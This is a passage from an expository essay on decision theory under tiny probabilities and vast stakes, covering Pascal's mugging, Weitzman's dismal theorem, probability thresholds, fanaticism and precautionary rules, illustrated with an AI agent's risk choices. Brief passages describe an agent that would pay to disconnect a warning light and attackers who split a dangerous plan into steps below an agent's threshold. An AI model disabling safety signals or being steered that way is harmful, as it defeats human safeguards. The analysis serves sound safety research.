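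Even then, the victim may sensibly pay without believing the mugger. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability that the mugger is telling the truth rises from 1/X to a billion divided by X, and multiplying by the X lives at stake gives an expected billion lives saved. The decision therefore depends on the strength of the evidence instead of the size of the claim. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever, since the victim pays while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying.

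The penalty is also not enough without a preference for simple hypotheses. If saving X lives has probability 1/X for every X on an endless list, each possibility adds one expected life, so the sum diverges, as it does in the running example with losses of 2ⁿ. Yudkowsky therefore combined the penalty with a preference for simple hypotheses, but still called the problem "wide-open".

In the running example, dividing each failure's probability by its loss of 2ⁿ lowers the expected loss to 0.01, so the agent runs the procedure. Hanson's argument does not justify this division, because it concerns how few people can have unusual influence over many others and gives no reason to think a machine's worst faults are its rarest.

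### Opposite possibilities that cancel out

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to keep both unbounded utility and the ordinary decision rule. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal now assigns lower probabilities to larger promised rewards. The mugger replies that, for each number x, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising him x days of bliss. Pascal gives this story a probability of only one in 1,000 quadrillion, but his expected reward still diverges, because an infinite sum multiplied by a tiny positive number is infinite. He could choose probabilities that fall faster, but his only reason would be to avoid handing over his wallet.

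A stranger then points out that Pascal has considered vast rewards only for handing over the wallet. Someone else in the alley might give him the same reward for refusing. If every possible reward for paying is matched by an equally probable reward of the same size for refusing, Pascal can ignore both. Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's request is evidence against his story, since a being with unlimited powers would have little need for a wallet.

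Yudkowsky had already objected that the possibilities would never balance exactly. The mugger's words are at least slightly better evidence for one outcome than for its opposite, and with stakes this large even a minute difference determines the choice. In the running example, suppose that declining the procedure also exposes the agent to an endless list of failures, with the same probabilities and the same losses of 2ⁿ. If we pair each failure from running the procedure with its counterpart from declining, they cancel, and the agent runs the procedure for its gain of 1. But if each failure from running is 1% more probable than its counterpart, each pair leaves a net expected loss of 0.0001, and the sum is infinite again.

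The symmetry is believable for a stranger's magic powers, because Pascal knows nothing that favours either side, but less believable for most real dangers. Hiller and Hasan accept that driving a car is more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it, and that standing near a mugger raises the risk of a blow to the head. In these cases Pascal cannot cancel the possibilities against each other, however small they are.

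In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future, which everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of these effects are symmetrical. Their reply therefore depends on what we know about each danger, and it is not a general rule that an AI system could use for divergent sums.

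### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) asks how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The answer depends on how poor people might be by then, because an extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. In a standard model, if consumption falls to 1% of today's level, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it is now.

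If the logarithm of future consumption followed a normal distribution with a known spread, the average value of the extra unit would be finite. But economists have to estimate the spread from limited data. Accounting for this uncertainty replaces the normal distribution with a fat-tailed one, in which probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The value of the extra unit grows exponentially with the size of a collapse in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, while the probability of the collapse shrinks only like a power of its size. The average is therefore infinite for any finite amount of data.

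To make the average finite, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives it from a number resembling the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people will give up to reduce a small risk of death. If this value is 100 times a person's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. According to the dismal theorem, as this value rises without limit, so does the amount people should give up today. Weitzman concedes that a bound easily removes the infinity, but argues that the result then depends heavily on a bound we don't understand. In the running example, the result likewise depends heavily on the ceiling when losses grow as 4ⁿ.

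Weitzman used 22 studies cited in a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to estimate the chance of extreme warming. He estimated that if greenhouse gases doubled, there was about a 5% chance that the planet would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance that it would warm by more than 20°C. These estimates allow for further warming from gases released by thawing soils. He called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that such uncertainty makes the tail more important.

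The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special conditions, which Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, finds do not hold in a wide range of cases. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Suppose that as consumption c approaches 0, its probability density is proportional to cᵏ and its utility falls like −c^(1−α), where α is greater than 1 and measures aversion to risk. The expected utility is finite exactly when

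k + 2 − α > 0

With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left side is 1, so expected utility is finite despite the fat tail. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, the left side is −0.5, so expected utility is minus infinity.

Nordhaus also objects to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Under such a function, it would be worth spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the probability of an impact were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Societies accept some tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. And if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids could not affect the choice between policies, even if the expected loss from them were infinite.

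Nordhaus suggests a test, illustrated by the choice of how far from a fault line to allow buildings. An analyst works out the best distance while ignoring earthquakes with a probability below 1% a year, then repeats the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance settles quickly, the tail hardly matters. If it settles slowly, the tail matters but a best policy still exists, as with losses of 1.99ⁿ in the running example. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and beyond, there is no best policy. Nordhaus found no evidence that climate change belongs in the last group. Records of the ancient climate gave a fairly high but secure upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and past collapses in consumption did not seem to have a fat enough tail.

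This is a good reply to the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but a weaker one to the claim that the answer depends on the bound. Economic history contains only disasters that left someone to record them, so it provides little evidence about a collapse that would end civilisation. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Even when the expected loss is finite, an analyst may have to include losses well beyond any in the historical record before the best policy stops changing.

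## Ignoring catastrophes below a probability threshold

A designer can have the agent ignore every probability below some threshold, instead of putting a ceiling on utility. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the eighteenth century for the St. Petersburg game, writing that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". In the game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. The prize is usually small, but every possible number of tosses adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. The arithmetic is the same as in the running example with losses of 2ⁿ.

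Kosonen (2022) describes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* how two philosophers have revived the idea of ignoring very small probabilities. Bradley Monton argues that rationality requires this, because people live only once and maximising expected utility gives too little weight to how that one life actually goes. Nicholas Smith argues only that rationality permits it, because making decisions is a practical activity and nobody can demand infinite precision from it.

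In the simplest version, the agent drops every outcome below the threshold and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. It should do this only when making decisions, and keep the original probabilities for learning, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. In the running example, an agent with a threshold of one in a million ignores failure 20, which has a probability of about one in 100 million. Evidence that favours failure 20 by a thousand to one raises that probability to about one in 100,000, and the agent then takes the failure into account.

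The rule's main attraction is that it stops Pascal's mugger. In Bostrom's version, Pascal gives the mugger's story a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Monton would ignore anything less probable than about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row. He would therefore keep his wallet whatever the mugger promised. Unlike a ceiling on utility, the rule still lets a million deaths count a million times as much as one.

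Other thresholds have been much higher. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, since reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, also based on death rates. The table applies these thresholds to the running example with losses of 2ⁿ, where each failure the agent counts adds 0.01 to the expected loss.

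| Threshold | Failures counted | Combined probability of the rest | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 6 | 1 in 6,400 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 10 | 1 in 102,400 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 13 | 1 in 819,200 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 44 | about 1 in 1.8 quadrillion | 0.44 |

The expected loss is now small instead of infinite, so the agent runs the procedure for a gain of 1 under all four thresholds. If the gain were 0.2, it would decline under Monton's threshold and run the procedure under the other three. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold. Kosonen finds this less reasonable in ethics, where the question is which option is better, not just what one person prefers.

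### What the agent leaves out

By result A, only finitely many failures can reach any given threshold, so the agent ignores all the others, whatever its prior. It compares each failure with the threshold separately, without checking their combined probability. With a threshold of one in a million, it ignores every failure from the fourteenth on, although together these have a probability of 1.22 in a million. If the engineers had listed them as a single hazard, "any failure after the thirteenth", the agent would have counted it.

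The gap is much larger under some of the earlier priors. With probabilities of 0.01/(n(n+1)), the ignored failures have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. If there are 99 million failures at 1 in 100 million each, the agent ignores a 99% chance of disaster.

People also usually still care about risks as small as one in a million. Environmental regulators in the United States commonly try to keep a person's added lifetime risk of cancer from a pollutant between one in 10,000 and one in a million. In a country of 300 million people, a risk of one in a million for each person means about 300 cases. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air above a crowd, where everyone enjoys the noise. The bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person, but quite likely to hit somebody. If we considered each person separately and ignored the small risk to them, we would approve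 of the shot.

### Dividing a danger until it disappears

Suppose the total probability of failure is 0.03 and every failure causes a loss of 50. Running the procedure has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the agent should decline. Suppose the engineers then describe each failure more precisely by adding the second of the coming year in which it would happen. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. If all are equally likely, no version of any failure has a probability above about one in a billion. An agent with a threshold of one in a million therefore ignores them all and runs the procedure, although nothing about the procedure has changed. If the engineers divide the outcomes without a failure in the same way, every outcome falls below the threshold and the agent can't use the rule to decide.

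Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as the same unless the agent prefers one to the other. All the failures with a loss of 50 then count as one outcome with a probability of 0.03, and the agent declines. But this works only if the losses are exactly equal. If the loss is slightly larger the later the failure happens, the failures count as separate outcomes again. Kosonen gives the example of a dart thrown at a board on which every point has a different value. The probability of hitting any particular point may be 0, so lowering the threshold doesn't help either.

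Merging equal outcomes also leaves a problem with dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 3%. Option A pays $10 for the numbers 1 to 50, $100 for 51 and nothing for the rest. Option B is the same except that it pays $100 for 50. The agent ignores the $100 prizes, which have probabilities of 1% in A and 2% in B, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It then values A at about $5.05 and B at $5.00, so it chooses A, although B pays more for 50 and the same for every other number.

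The agent could instead ignore improbable states of the world, such as "the machine picks 51". It would then ignore the same states for both options, find them equal, and could use the full expected values to break the tie in favour of B. But what counts as a state now depends on which options the agent is comparing, and its preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose it ignores states with a probability below 2%:

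- Option A pays $1,000 for the numbers 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. The agent prefers A, which is worth $20 on average.
- Option C pays $1,000 for the number 1 and $1 otherwise. Compared with B, only the number 1 favours C, and the agent ignores it. It prefers B.
- Compared with A, C pays the same for 1, less for 2 and more for all the other numbers. The agent ignores 1 and 2 as separate states, so it prefers C.

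A better repair applies the threshold to the tails. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the worst millionth and the best millionth of the probability. Splitting a failure into separate outcomes by the second in which it happens now makes almost no difference, because the agent still counts nearly all of the 3% chance of failure. This version also passes the dominance tests above.

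In a related version, the agent treats any larger loss as equal to the largest loss it has at least a one-in-a-million chance of reaching or exceeding. In the running example with losses of 2ⁿ, that level is 16,384, the loss from failure 14, because failures from the fourteenth on have a combined probability of 1.22 in a million, and those from the fifteenth on only 0.61 in a million. The expected loss is 0.15, the same as with a fixed ceiling of 16,384 on losses, but here the height of the ceiling depends on the prior.

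### Paying to disconnect a warning light

Tail thresholds have a different flaw, which Kosonen considers serious. Any sensible agent would rather get nothing than take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1 million. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of being offered this gamble, and otherwise gets $1. A plan to take the gamble has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, which an agent with a 2% threshold ignores. The plan also raises the chance of gaining $1 from 98% to 99%. The agent therefore prefers to commit to the gamble in advance, however large the possible loss.

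The same thing can happen with a threshold of one in a million. Suppose a warning light comes on with a probability of 1.5 in a million, and that the procedure then has an even chance of causing a catastrophe. If the agent sees the light, it will stop and give up its gain of 1. Beforehand, the catastrophe has a probability of only 0.75 in a million, so the agent ignores it and sees the light only as something that could make it lose the gain. It would give up a small amount to have the light disconnected, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

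An agent could avoid paying by choosing the best plan at the start and sticking to it. But that plan includes carrying on when the light comes on, which means accepting a 50% chance of catastrophe for a gain of 1. Kosonen argues that no reasonable view recommends such a choice.

Judging whole plans does help when an agent repeats the same action. If each run of a procedure has an independent 0.9-in-a-million chance of failure, an agent that judges each run separately ignores the danger every time, yet a million runs have a 59% chance of at least one failure. Monton and Smith reply that we should judge similar choices together. Someone then has to decide which runs to group, such as those of one machine, one company or a whole industry. Grouping choices doesn't help with the warning light, where the agent runs the procedure only once.

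### The devil's trades

A more general argument in Beckstead and Thomas (2024), *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, is also a problem for any threshold. Kosonen's overview, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, retells their main example. You have one year left to live, and the devil offers you a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. You accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², which is only about 0.1% lower, and you accept again. After 50,000 such trades, your chance of living 10^50,000 years is less than one in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die at once. Stopping after ten trades would have given you a 99% chance of ten billion years.

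Beckstead and Thomas find three possible responses:

- A reckless agent accepts every trade and the near-certain death that follows.
- A timid agent refuses some trade, although it would lower the probability only very slightly and the devil could make the reward as large as he liked.
- A non-transitive agent agrees that each trade is an improvement on the one before, but denies that the last is better than the first.

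A probability threshold makes an agent timid. With a threshold of one in a million, it accepts the first 13,808 trades and refuses the next, however many extra years it offers, because that trade would take its chance of survival just below the threshold. The argument also works for losses. A 99.9% chance of losing 10 seems worse than a certain loss of 1, a slightly smaller chance of losing 100 seems worse still, and so on. Someone who accepts every step has to agree that avoiding a sufficiently terrible catastrophe is worth a certain loss of 1, however improbable the catastrophe is.

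Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, no single trade seems to turn a probability worth considering into a negligible one, although the whole series does. This explains well why every trade looks attractive, but it is less useful to a programmer, who has to choose a specific number. The agent will then refuse one trade in the series only because it takes the probability below that number.

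### The dispute over fanaticism

Philosophers call the reckless position fanaticism, the view that for any certain gain and any probability above zero, however tiny, some larger gain at that probability is better. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) begins with a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson accepts the fanatical answer because the consequences of rejecting it seem worse. People who reject it have to give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trading probability for value. Their judgements must be either inconsistent across lotteries with the same structure or absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. They have to let their beliefs about distant events that they can't affect change what they should do. They may also have to accept judgements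 that they know they would reject if they learned more.

The most surprising drawback involves distant events. Barrett illustrates it with five equally likely states and two options: one saves one life for certain, and the other, a long shot, saves 1,000 lives in one state and none in the others. Some people also live on a distant planet, and our choice doesn't affect how many.

| Lives | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
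|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Long shot plus planet | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With either option, the total has a 20% chance each of being 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives. In the remaining 20%, the total is 5 lives with the safe option and 1,000 with the long shot. The long shot is therefore better by stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of reaching each level of value, regardless of which state produces it. With a million states instead of five, the same construction works for a long shot with a probability of one in a million. Someone who prefers the safe option must either change their mind because of the distant planet or reject stochastic dominance.

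But fanatics can't keep both principles in full either. Barrett describes two gambles that depend on the same pointer and the same coin tosses. Gamble L pays 2 if the pointer lands on the left, and 4, 8, 16 and so on, depending on the tosses, if it lands on the right. Gamble R swaps left and right. The gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so by stochastic dominance they are equally good. If L is added to each, L plus L pays 4, 8, 16 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while R plus L pays 6, 10, 18 and so on with the same probabilities. Each prize from R plus L is 2 more than the equally likely prize from L plus L, so adding the same gamble to two equally good ones has made one of them better.

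Fanatics can limit the principle about distant events to gambles with finitely many outcomes, or to distant events that are statistically independent of our choices. Barrett objects that the reason for ignoring a distant planet is that we can't affect it, and that this reason applies equally to the cases these limits exclude.

Fanatics must also value some gambles above every possible outcome of those gambles. In the running example with losses of 2ⁿ and no ceiling, an agent that maximises expected utility would rather suffer failure 1,000 for certain than run a procedure that has a 99% chance of being sound. Such an agent is also easy to exploit. Suppose it owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. It will pay a small fee to swap this for a ticket to a separate game in which every prize is $1 higher. Once it learns what the new ticket has won, it will pay any finite sum to get the old,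 unplayed ticket back. Barrett concludes that fanatics and non-fanatics both face sequences of trades that lose money for certain, but the fanatic's losses can be far larger.

Barrett's argument undermines the claim that consistency forces us to be fanatics, but ignoring a catastrophe can still be unsafe, as the warning light example shows. His strongest evidence is intuition about cases where someone gives up a guaranteed benefit for a remote chance of a vast one. An agent that gives up a small gain to avoid a remote disaster seems much less unreasonable, unless someone is inventing disasters to control it.

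### Small additions to a danger that already exists

Real decisions rarely involve a disaster that is impossible unless we act. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that someone deciding whether to vote, or whether to spend money on preventing human extinction, can usually change a substantial probability only slightly. A rule for ignoring small probabilities must therefore also specify how to treat small changes in large ones.

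Barrett prefers to ignore small chances of making a difference. Suppose exactly one of a million procedures is faulty, and nobody knows which. Running any procedure gains 1, but running the faulty one also causes a loss of 1,000,001. An agent that ignores any one-in-a-million chance of making things worse will run them all. It gains a million and loses 1,000,001, so it is certain to end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

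This case follows the pattern of Tarsney's proof that, under three modest assumptions, no agent can always prefer a sufficiently large certain improvement to a sufficiently small shift in probability. The assumptions are that the agent's preferences don't form a cycle, that it prefers a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain, and that every outcome can be improved on. Barrett accepts that his preferred rule can lead an agent around a cycle, paying at each step.

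An agent with a tail threshold would run one of the million procedures and, before learning the result, decline the second, because the two together have a two-in-a-million chance of including the faulty one. But if a disaster already has a 1% chance of happening for other reasons, the agent gives full weight to an action that raises that chance by one in a billion billion. The threshold is therefore often no use for dismissing far-fetched fears, since most of the worst disasters already have some appreciable chance of happening.

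Tarsney (2026) concludes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If that is right, decision theory leaves a designer considerable freedom in how much weight to give improbable catastrophes.

### A cutoff inside an AI agent

*Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) proposes building such a cutoff into AI agents, so that nobody can manipulate them with Pascal-type offers. It combines a threshold for "rationally negligible" probabilities with bounded utilities and calibrated priors, and recommends choosing the threshold to suit the context. It aims to preserve dominance, but Kosonen's examples show that whether a threshold does so depends on what the agent applies it to.

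A threshold that protects an agent from muggers may help a different attacker. Someone who knows the threshold can divide a dangerous plan into steps that each add less than that to the probability of disaster. To prevent this, the agent and every copy of it would have to keep track of the risk they had already accepted.

The right threshold also depends on the number of copies. Suppose a developer wants the dangers that its agents ignore to have a combined probability of at most one in a million, and expects a million copies to make a thousand decisions each. Even if the agents apply the threshold to whole tails, it has to be about 10⁻¹⁵ per decision to guarantee this. With a threshold that low, the agents would no longer ignore a mugger whose story has a probability of 10⁻¹².

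## Precautionary rules and axioms for rare catastrophes

A probability threshold makes an agent pay less attention to improbable catastrophes. Supporters of precautionary rules instead want an agent to avoid some catastrophes even when the expected gain from taking the risk exceeds the expected loss. Most of these rules are called the precautionary principle. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky reached a related rule by changing one of the axioms behind expected utility.

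### Three rules with the same name

The best-known official wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, when serious or permanent environmental harm threatens, governments may not put off cost-effective preventive measures merely because the science is still uncertain. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers this close to a truism, because no reasonable rule would require full certainty before recommending a measure that is worth its cost. Other versions of the principle require more, and they are of different kinds.

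One version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new, requiring them to show that it is safe before they go ahead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* classes this as a procedural rule, separate from rules for making decisions. In the running example, a regulator might require the engineers to show that the total probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000. Ruling out the first seven failures is enough with the halving prior, but with Rissanen's slowly shrinking prior, even ruling out the first million is not. The regulator therefore has to specify which prior to use, as well as who must provide the evidence.

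A second version forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe. If a loss of 50 counts as catastrophic, the agent may not run the procedure, whatever the gain and however small the probability of failure.

The third version is a rule for choosing under ignorance, when nobody can say how likely the outcomes are. The usual candidate is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, cites a 1997 proposal by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to use maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. The worst outcome is −49 for running the procedure and 0 for declining, so an agent that follows maximin declines. It would keep declining until the gain reached 50.

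### When every option might be catastrophic

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the principle, but objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* (*Regulation* magazine, 2002) that the strong ban forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. Similarly, if the procedure in the running example is a repair to a chemical plant, the ban forbids both making the repair, which might introduce a new fault, and leaving the plant alone, which might let an old fault cause an explosion.

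Some philosophers have responded by restricting the principle. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner proposed a version based on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. If the engineers distrust their prior and the repair offers only a small saving, these conditions may hold, and then the rule requires them to decline. If the repair could save many lives, the second condition fails and the rule does not apply.

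Daniel Steel's version leaves its users to specify how severe a harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution should follow. Steel requires consistency, meaning that the standards must not forbid the precaution they recommend. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers the less costly ones. Suppose the engineers count any fault they can imagine as sufficient evidence. Their standards then forbid both repairing the plant and leaving it alone, and so fail the consistency test. If they count only faults that have occurred in similar equipment, perhaps only the old fault qualifies, and they should make the repair.

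This is a good answer to Sunstein, but much of the decision then depends on the standard of evidence. A slightly higher or lower standard can reverse the recommendation, even with no new evidence about the plant.

### How plausible a catastrophe has to be

The ban and maximin both need a plausibility floor, a minimum standard that a catastrophe must meet before it counts. Otherwise anyone can block an action by imagining a disaster. A burden-of-proof rule needs one too, since no developer can rule out everything imaginable. The Rio wording depends much less on a floor, because it only removes one excuse for delay and still requires measures to be cost-effective.

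Any such floor has problems when the list of catastrophes is infinite. If the floor is a probability, the rule has the same weaknesses as a probability threshold. Only finitely many mutually exclusive catastrophes can reach the floor, and engineers can push a failure below the floor by splitting it into more specific failures.

The floor could instead require a known mechanism. Infinitely many catastrophes can meet this standard together, because one mechanism may cover a family of them. If engineers know that a pump can burst, they have a mechanism for bursts at any pressure in some range. Describing the failures more finely doesn't exclude any of them, which is an advantage over a numerical floor. But requiring a known mechanism excludes dangers whose mechanism nobody has thought of, and these were a large part of the reason for wanting uniform caution.

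A mechanism also doesn't limit the size of the losses. Suppose two procedures share the same infinite list of possible failures, failure n causes a loss of 2ⁿ, and every failure is a thousand times more probable under the first procedure. Neither has a worst outcome, so maximin can't choose between them. The agent could decline both, unless declining also exposes it to unlimited losses.

### Conflicts with other principles of choice

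The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. The simplest version he examined ranks whichever action is less likely to cause a catastrophe higher, and ranks two actions equally if catastrophe is equally likely under both. Suppose plan A has a 0.9% chance of killing a million people and a 0.1% chance of killing a billion, and plan B has these chances reversed. Each plan has a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the rule ranks them equally, although A is clearly better. Stewart shows that this conflict remains without most of Peterson's other assumptions. Defenders of the principle can avoid it by dropping the clause about equal chances, and Stewart accepts that some may want to.

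Peterson's second version applies only if both catastrophes are equally bad, neither has a negligible probability, and one action is "sufficiently" more likely than the other to cause its catastrophe. The rule then ranks the other action higher. Peterson proved that this rule conflicts with a set of conditions that includes a complete ranking of the options and the principle that a better chance of ordinary benefits can exactly offset some increase in the chance of a catastrophe.

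Stefánsson strengthened the result by assuming only that the benefits can at least make up for the increase. His example of such a trade-off is AI research. Many scholars have warned of catastrophic risks from AI, but most people still support the research because it could bring benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses.

His proof builds a series of small trade-offs. Suppose the precautionary rule applies when one plan's chance of catastrophe is at least one percentage point higher than another's. Plan A has a 1% chance of catastrophe, plan B has a 1.6% chance and larger benefits, and plan C has a 2.2% chance and still larger benefits. Neither step is big enough to trigger the rule, so the benefits may make B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B. By transitivity, C is then at least as good as A. But C's chance of catastrophe is 1.2 points higher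 than A's, so the rule ranks A above C. The proof also assumes that one can always make a catastrophe sufficiently more likely to trigger the rule, unless it is already almost certain. This assumption is mild, since otherwise the rule would never apply.

A defender could instead use a fixed limit, and prefer an action whose chance of catastrophe is at or below the limit to one that exceeds it. This version is compatible with transitivity, but Stefánsson shows that it conflicts with the principle that one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good in each of several parts that don't affect one another. Suppose the limit is 1%, and each of two pesticides has an independent 0.6% chance of causing the same catastrophe. A regulator who looks at each pesticide separately may approve both for their benefits. Together they have about a 1.2% chance of causing the catastrophe,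 which is above the limit, so under the rule the regulator should not have approved both.

This is less damaging than a violation of transitivity, since risks do add up. In practice, though, a regulator can't safely judge each pesticide as its application arrives, but has to consider together all the pesticides that anyone might ever submit.

Steel replied to Peterson that someone with only rough categories, such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", cannot tell when a benefit exactly offsets a risk. Stefánsson's weaker assumption avoids this objection, because people can judge that a large benefit is more than enough without measuring it. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that catastrophes and ordinary goods may have no common measure of value, and that Peterson's framework requires a list of every possible outcome. Stefánsson concedes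 that this requirement limits the result, but replies that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule for people who know their list is incomplete.

Stewart answers the objection about value by assuming only that an agent can say which options in a set are acceptable, not that it can rank them. The conflict then arises if there is just one pair of options in which the agent may accept a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. This makes the result very general, but also close to a restatement of the disagreement, because the precautionary rule forbids the riskier option in every such pair and the trade-off assumption permits it in at least one.

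These results show that a supporter of precaution must give something up, but they don't show what to give up. Someone who accepts no trade-offs at all stays consistent, but in the running example they would decline the procedure no matter how large the gain, even if the total probability of failure were one in a trillion. Stefánsson's results also don't apply under complete ignorance, where nobody can compare likelihoods, so they don't rule out maximin.

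Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. The agent first keeps the options that some reasonable probability assignment favours, then chooses cautiously among them. This method requires more than one prior. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so the agent first avoids catastrophe and then maximises expected utility.

### Arrow's axiom of monotone continuity

Chichilnisky's approach begins with monotone continuity, an axiom that the economist Kenneth Arrow used to derive expected utility. Suppose someone prefers option a to option b. Take a sequence of events that shrink until no possible world belongs to all of them, such as "a failure numbered above N happens". Then change one of the options so that it leads to some fixed bad outcome whenever the Nth event happens. Under the axiom, the person still prefers a to b once N is large enough.

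This is the same continuity from above used to prove result B, applied to preferences instead of probabilities. In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) cites the statistician Morris DeGroot's remark that a property of this type distinguishes countably additive probabilities from those that are only finitely additive.

Suppose an option gives the agent 1 for certain, but we add a loss of 50 if any failure after the Nth happens. The total probability of failure is 0.03. With the halving prior, the option is worth 0.25 when N is 1 and approaches 1 as N grows, so the agent prefers it to nothing, as the axiom requires. If the agent instead spreads the 0.03 evenly over the failures, which finite additivity permits, the option is worth −0.5 for every N, so the agent violates the axiom.

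Most people prefer one cent to nothing and nothing to death. Arrow saw that, by his axiom, they should then accept some sufficiently small risk of death for one cent, and he admitted that this may sound "outrageous at first blush". In an example from *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011), someone who values avoiding a death at $5.5 million would accept a risk of death of about five in a billion for an extra three cents. But people take larger risks for small rewards whenever they cross a busy road to save a little money, so the consequence may be less outrageous than it sounds.

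### Insensitivity to rare events

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, calls a ranking insensitive to rare events if, whenever it puts one option above another, there is some ε > 0 such that no change to the options' outcomes on an event with probability below ε can reverse their order.

She proves that expected utility is insensitive in this sense if utility is bounded. In the running example, suppose all utilities lie between −50 and 50. Changing an option's outcomes on an event with probability p can then move its expected utility by at most 100p. Changing both options this way can narrow the gap between them by at most 200p. Running the procedure has an expected utility 0.5 higher than declining, so the ranking can't change if p is below 0.0025.

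Chichilnisky's 2009 paper adds that a ranking satisfies monotone continuity if and only if it is insensitive to rare events. Part of the proof assumes that the measure of the shrinking events approaches 0. This is true for every countably additive probability, but not for length on an infinite line, which the paper also uses as a measure.

The proof about expected utility is correct, but the word "insensitive" overstates the result, because ε depends on the options and on the bound. If utilities can range from minus a billion to a billion, the same calculation gives an ε of about 1 in 8 billion. The probability of failure 20 is then well above ε, and a loss of a billion from that failure is enough to make the agent decline, as we saw earlier. An agent that maximises expected utility neglects sufficiently improbable catastrophes only because the bound limits how bad they can be.

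### Chichilnisky's criterion

Chichilnisky replaces monotone continuity with a requirement that the ranking be sensitive to rare events. Her axioms, in the 2009 version, are:

- The ranking is linear and continuous in the utilities of the outcomes, where two options are close only if their utilities are close in practically every state.
- It is sensitive to rare events.
- It is sensitive to frequent events, so rare ones alone do not determine it.

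Every ranking that satisfies all three is a weighted sum of an expected utility and a second term. The second term uses a purely finitely additive measure, which contains no countably additive part. For a numbered list of states, Chichilnisky's example of such a term is the limit that the utilities approach far along the list. If w is the weight of the second term, then

value = (1 − w) × expected utility + w × limit of the utilities

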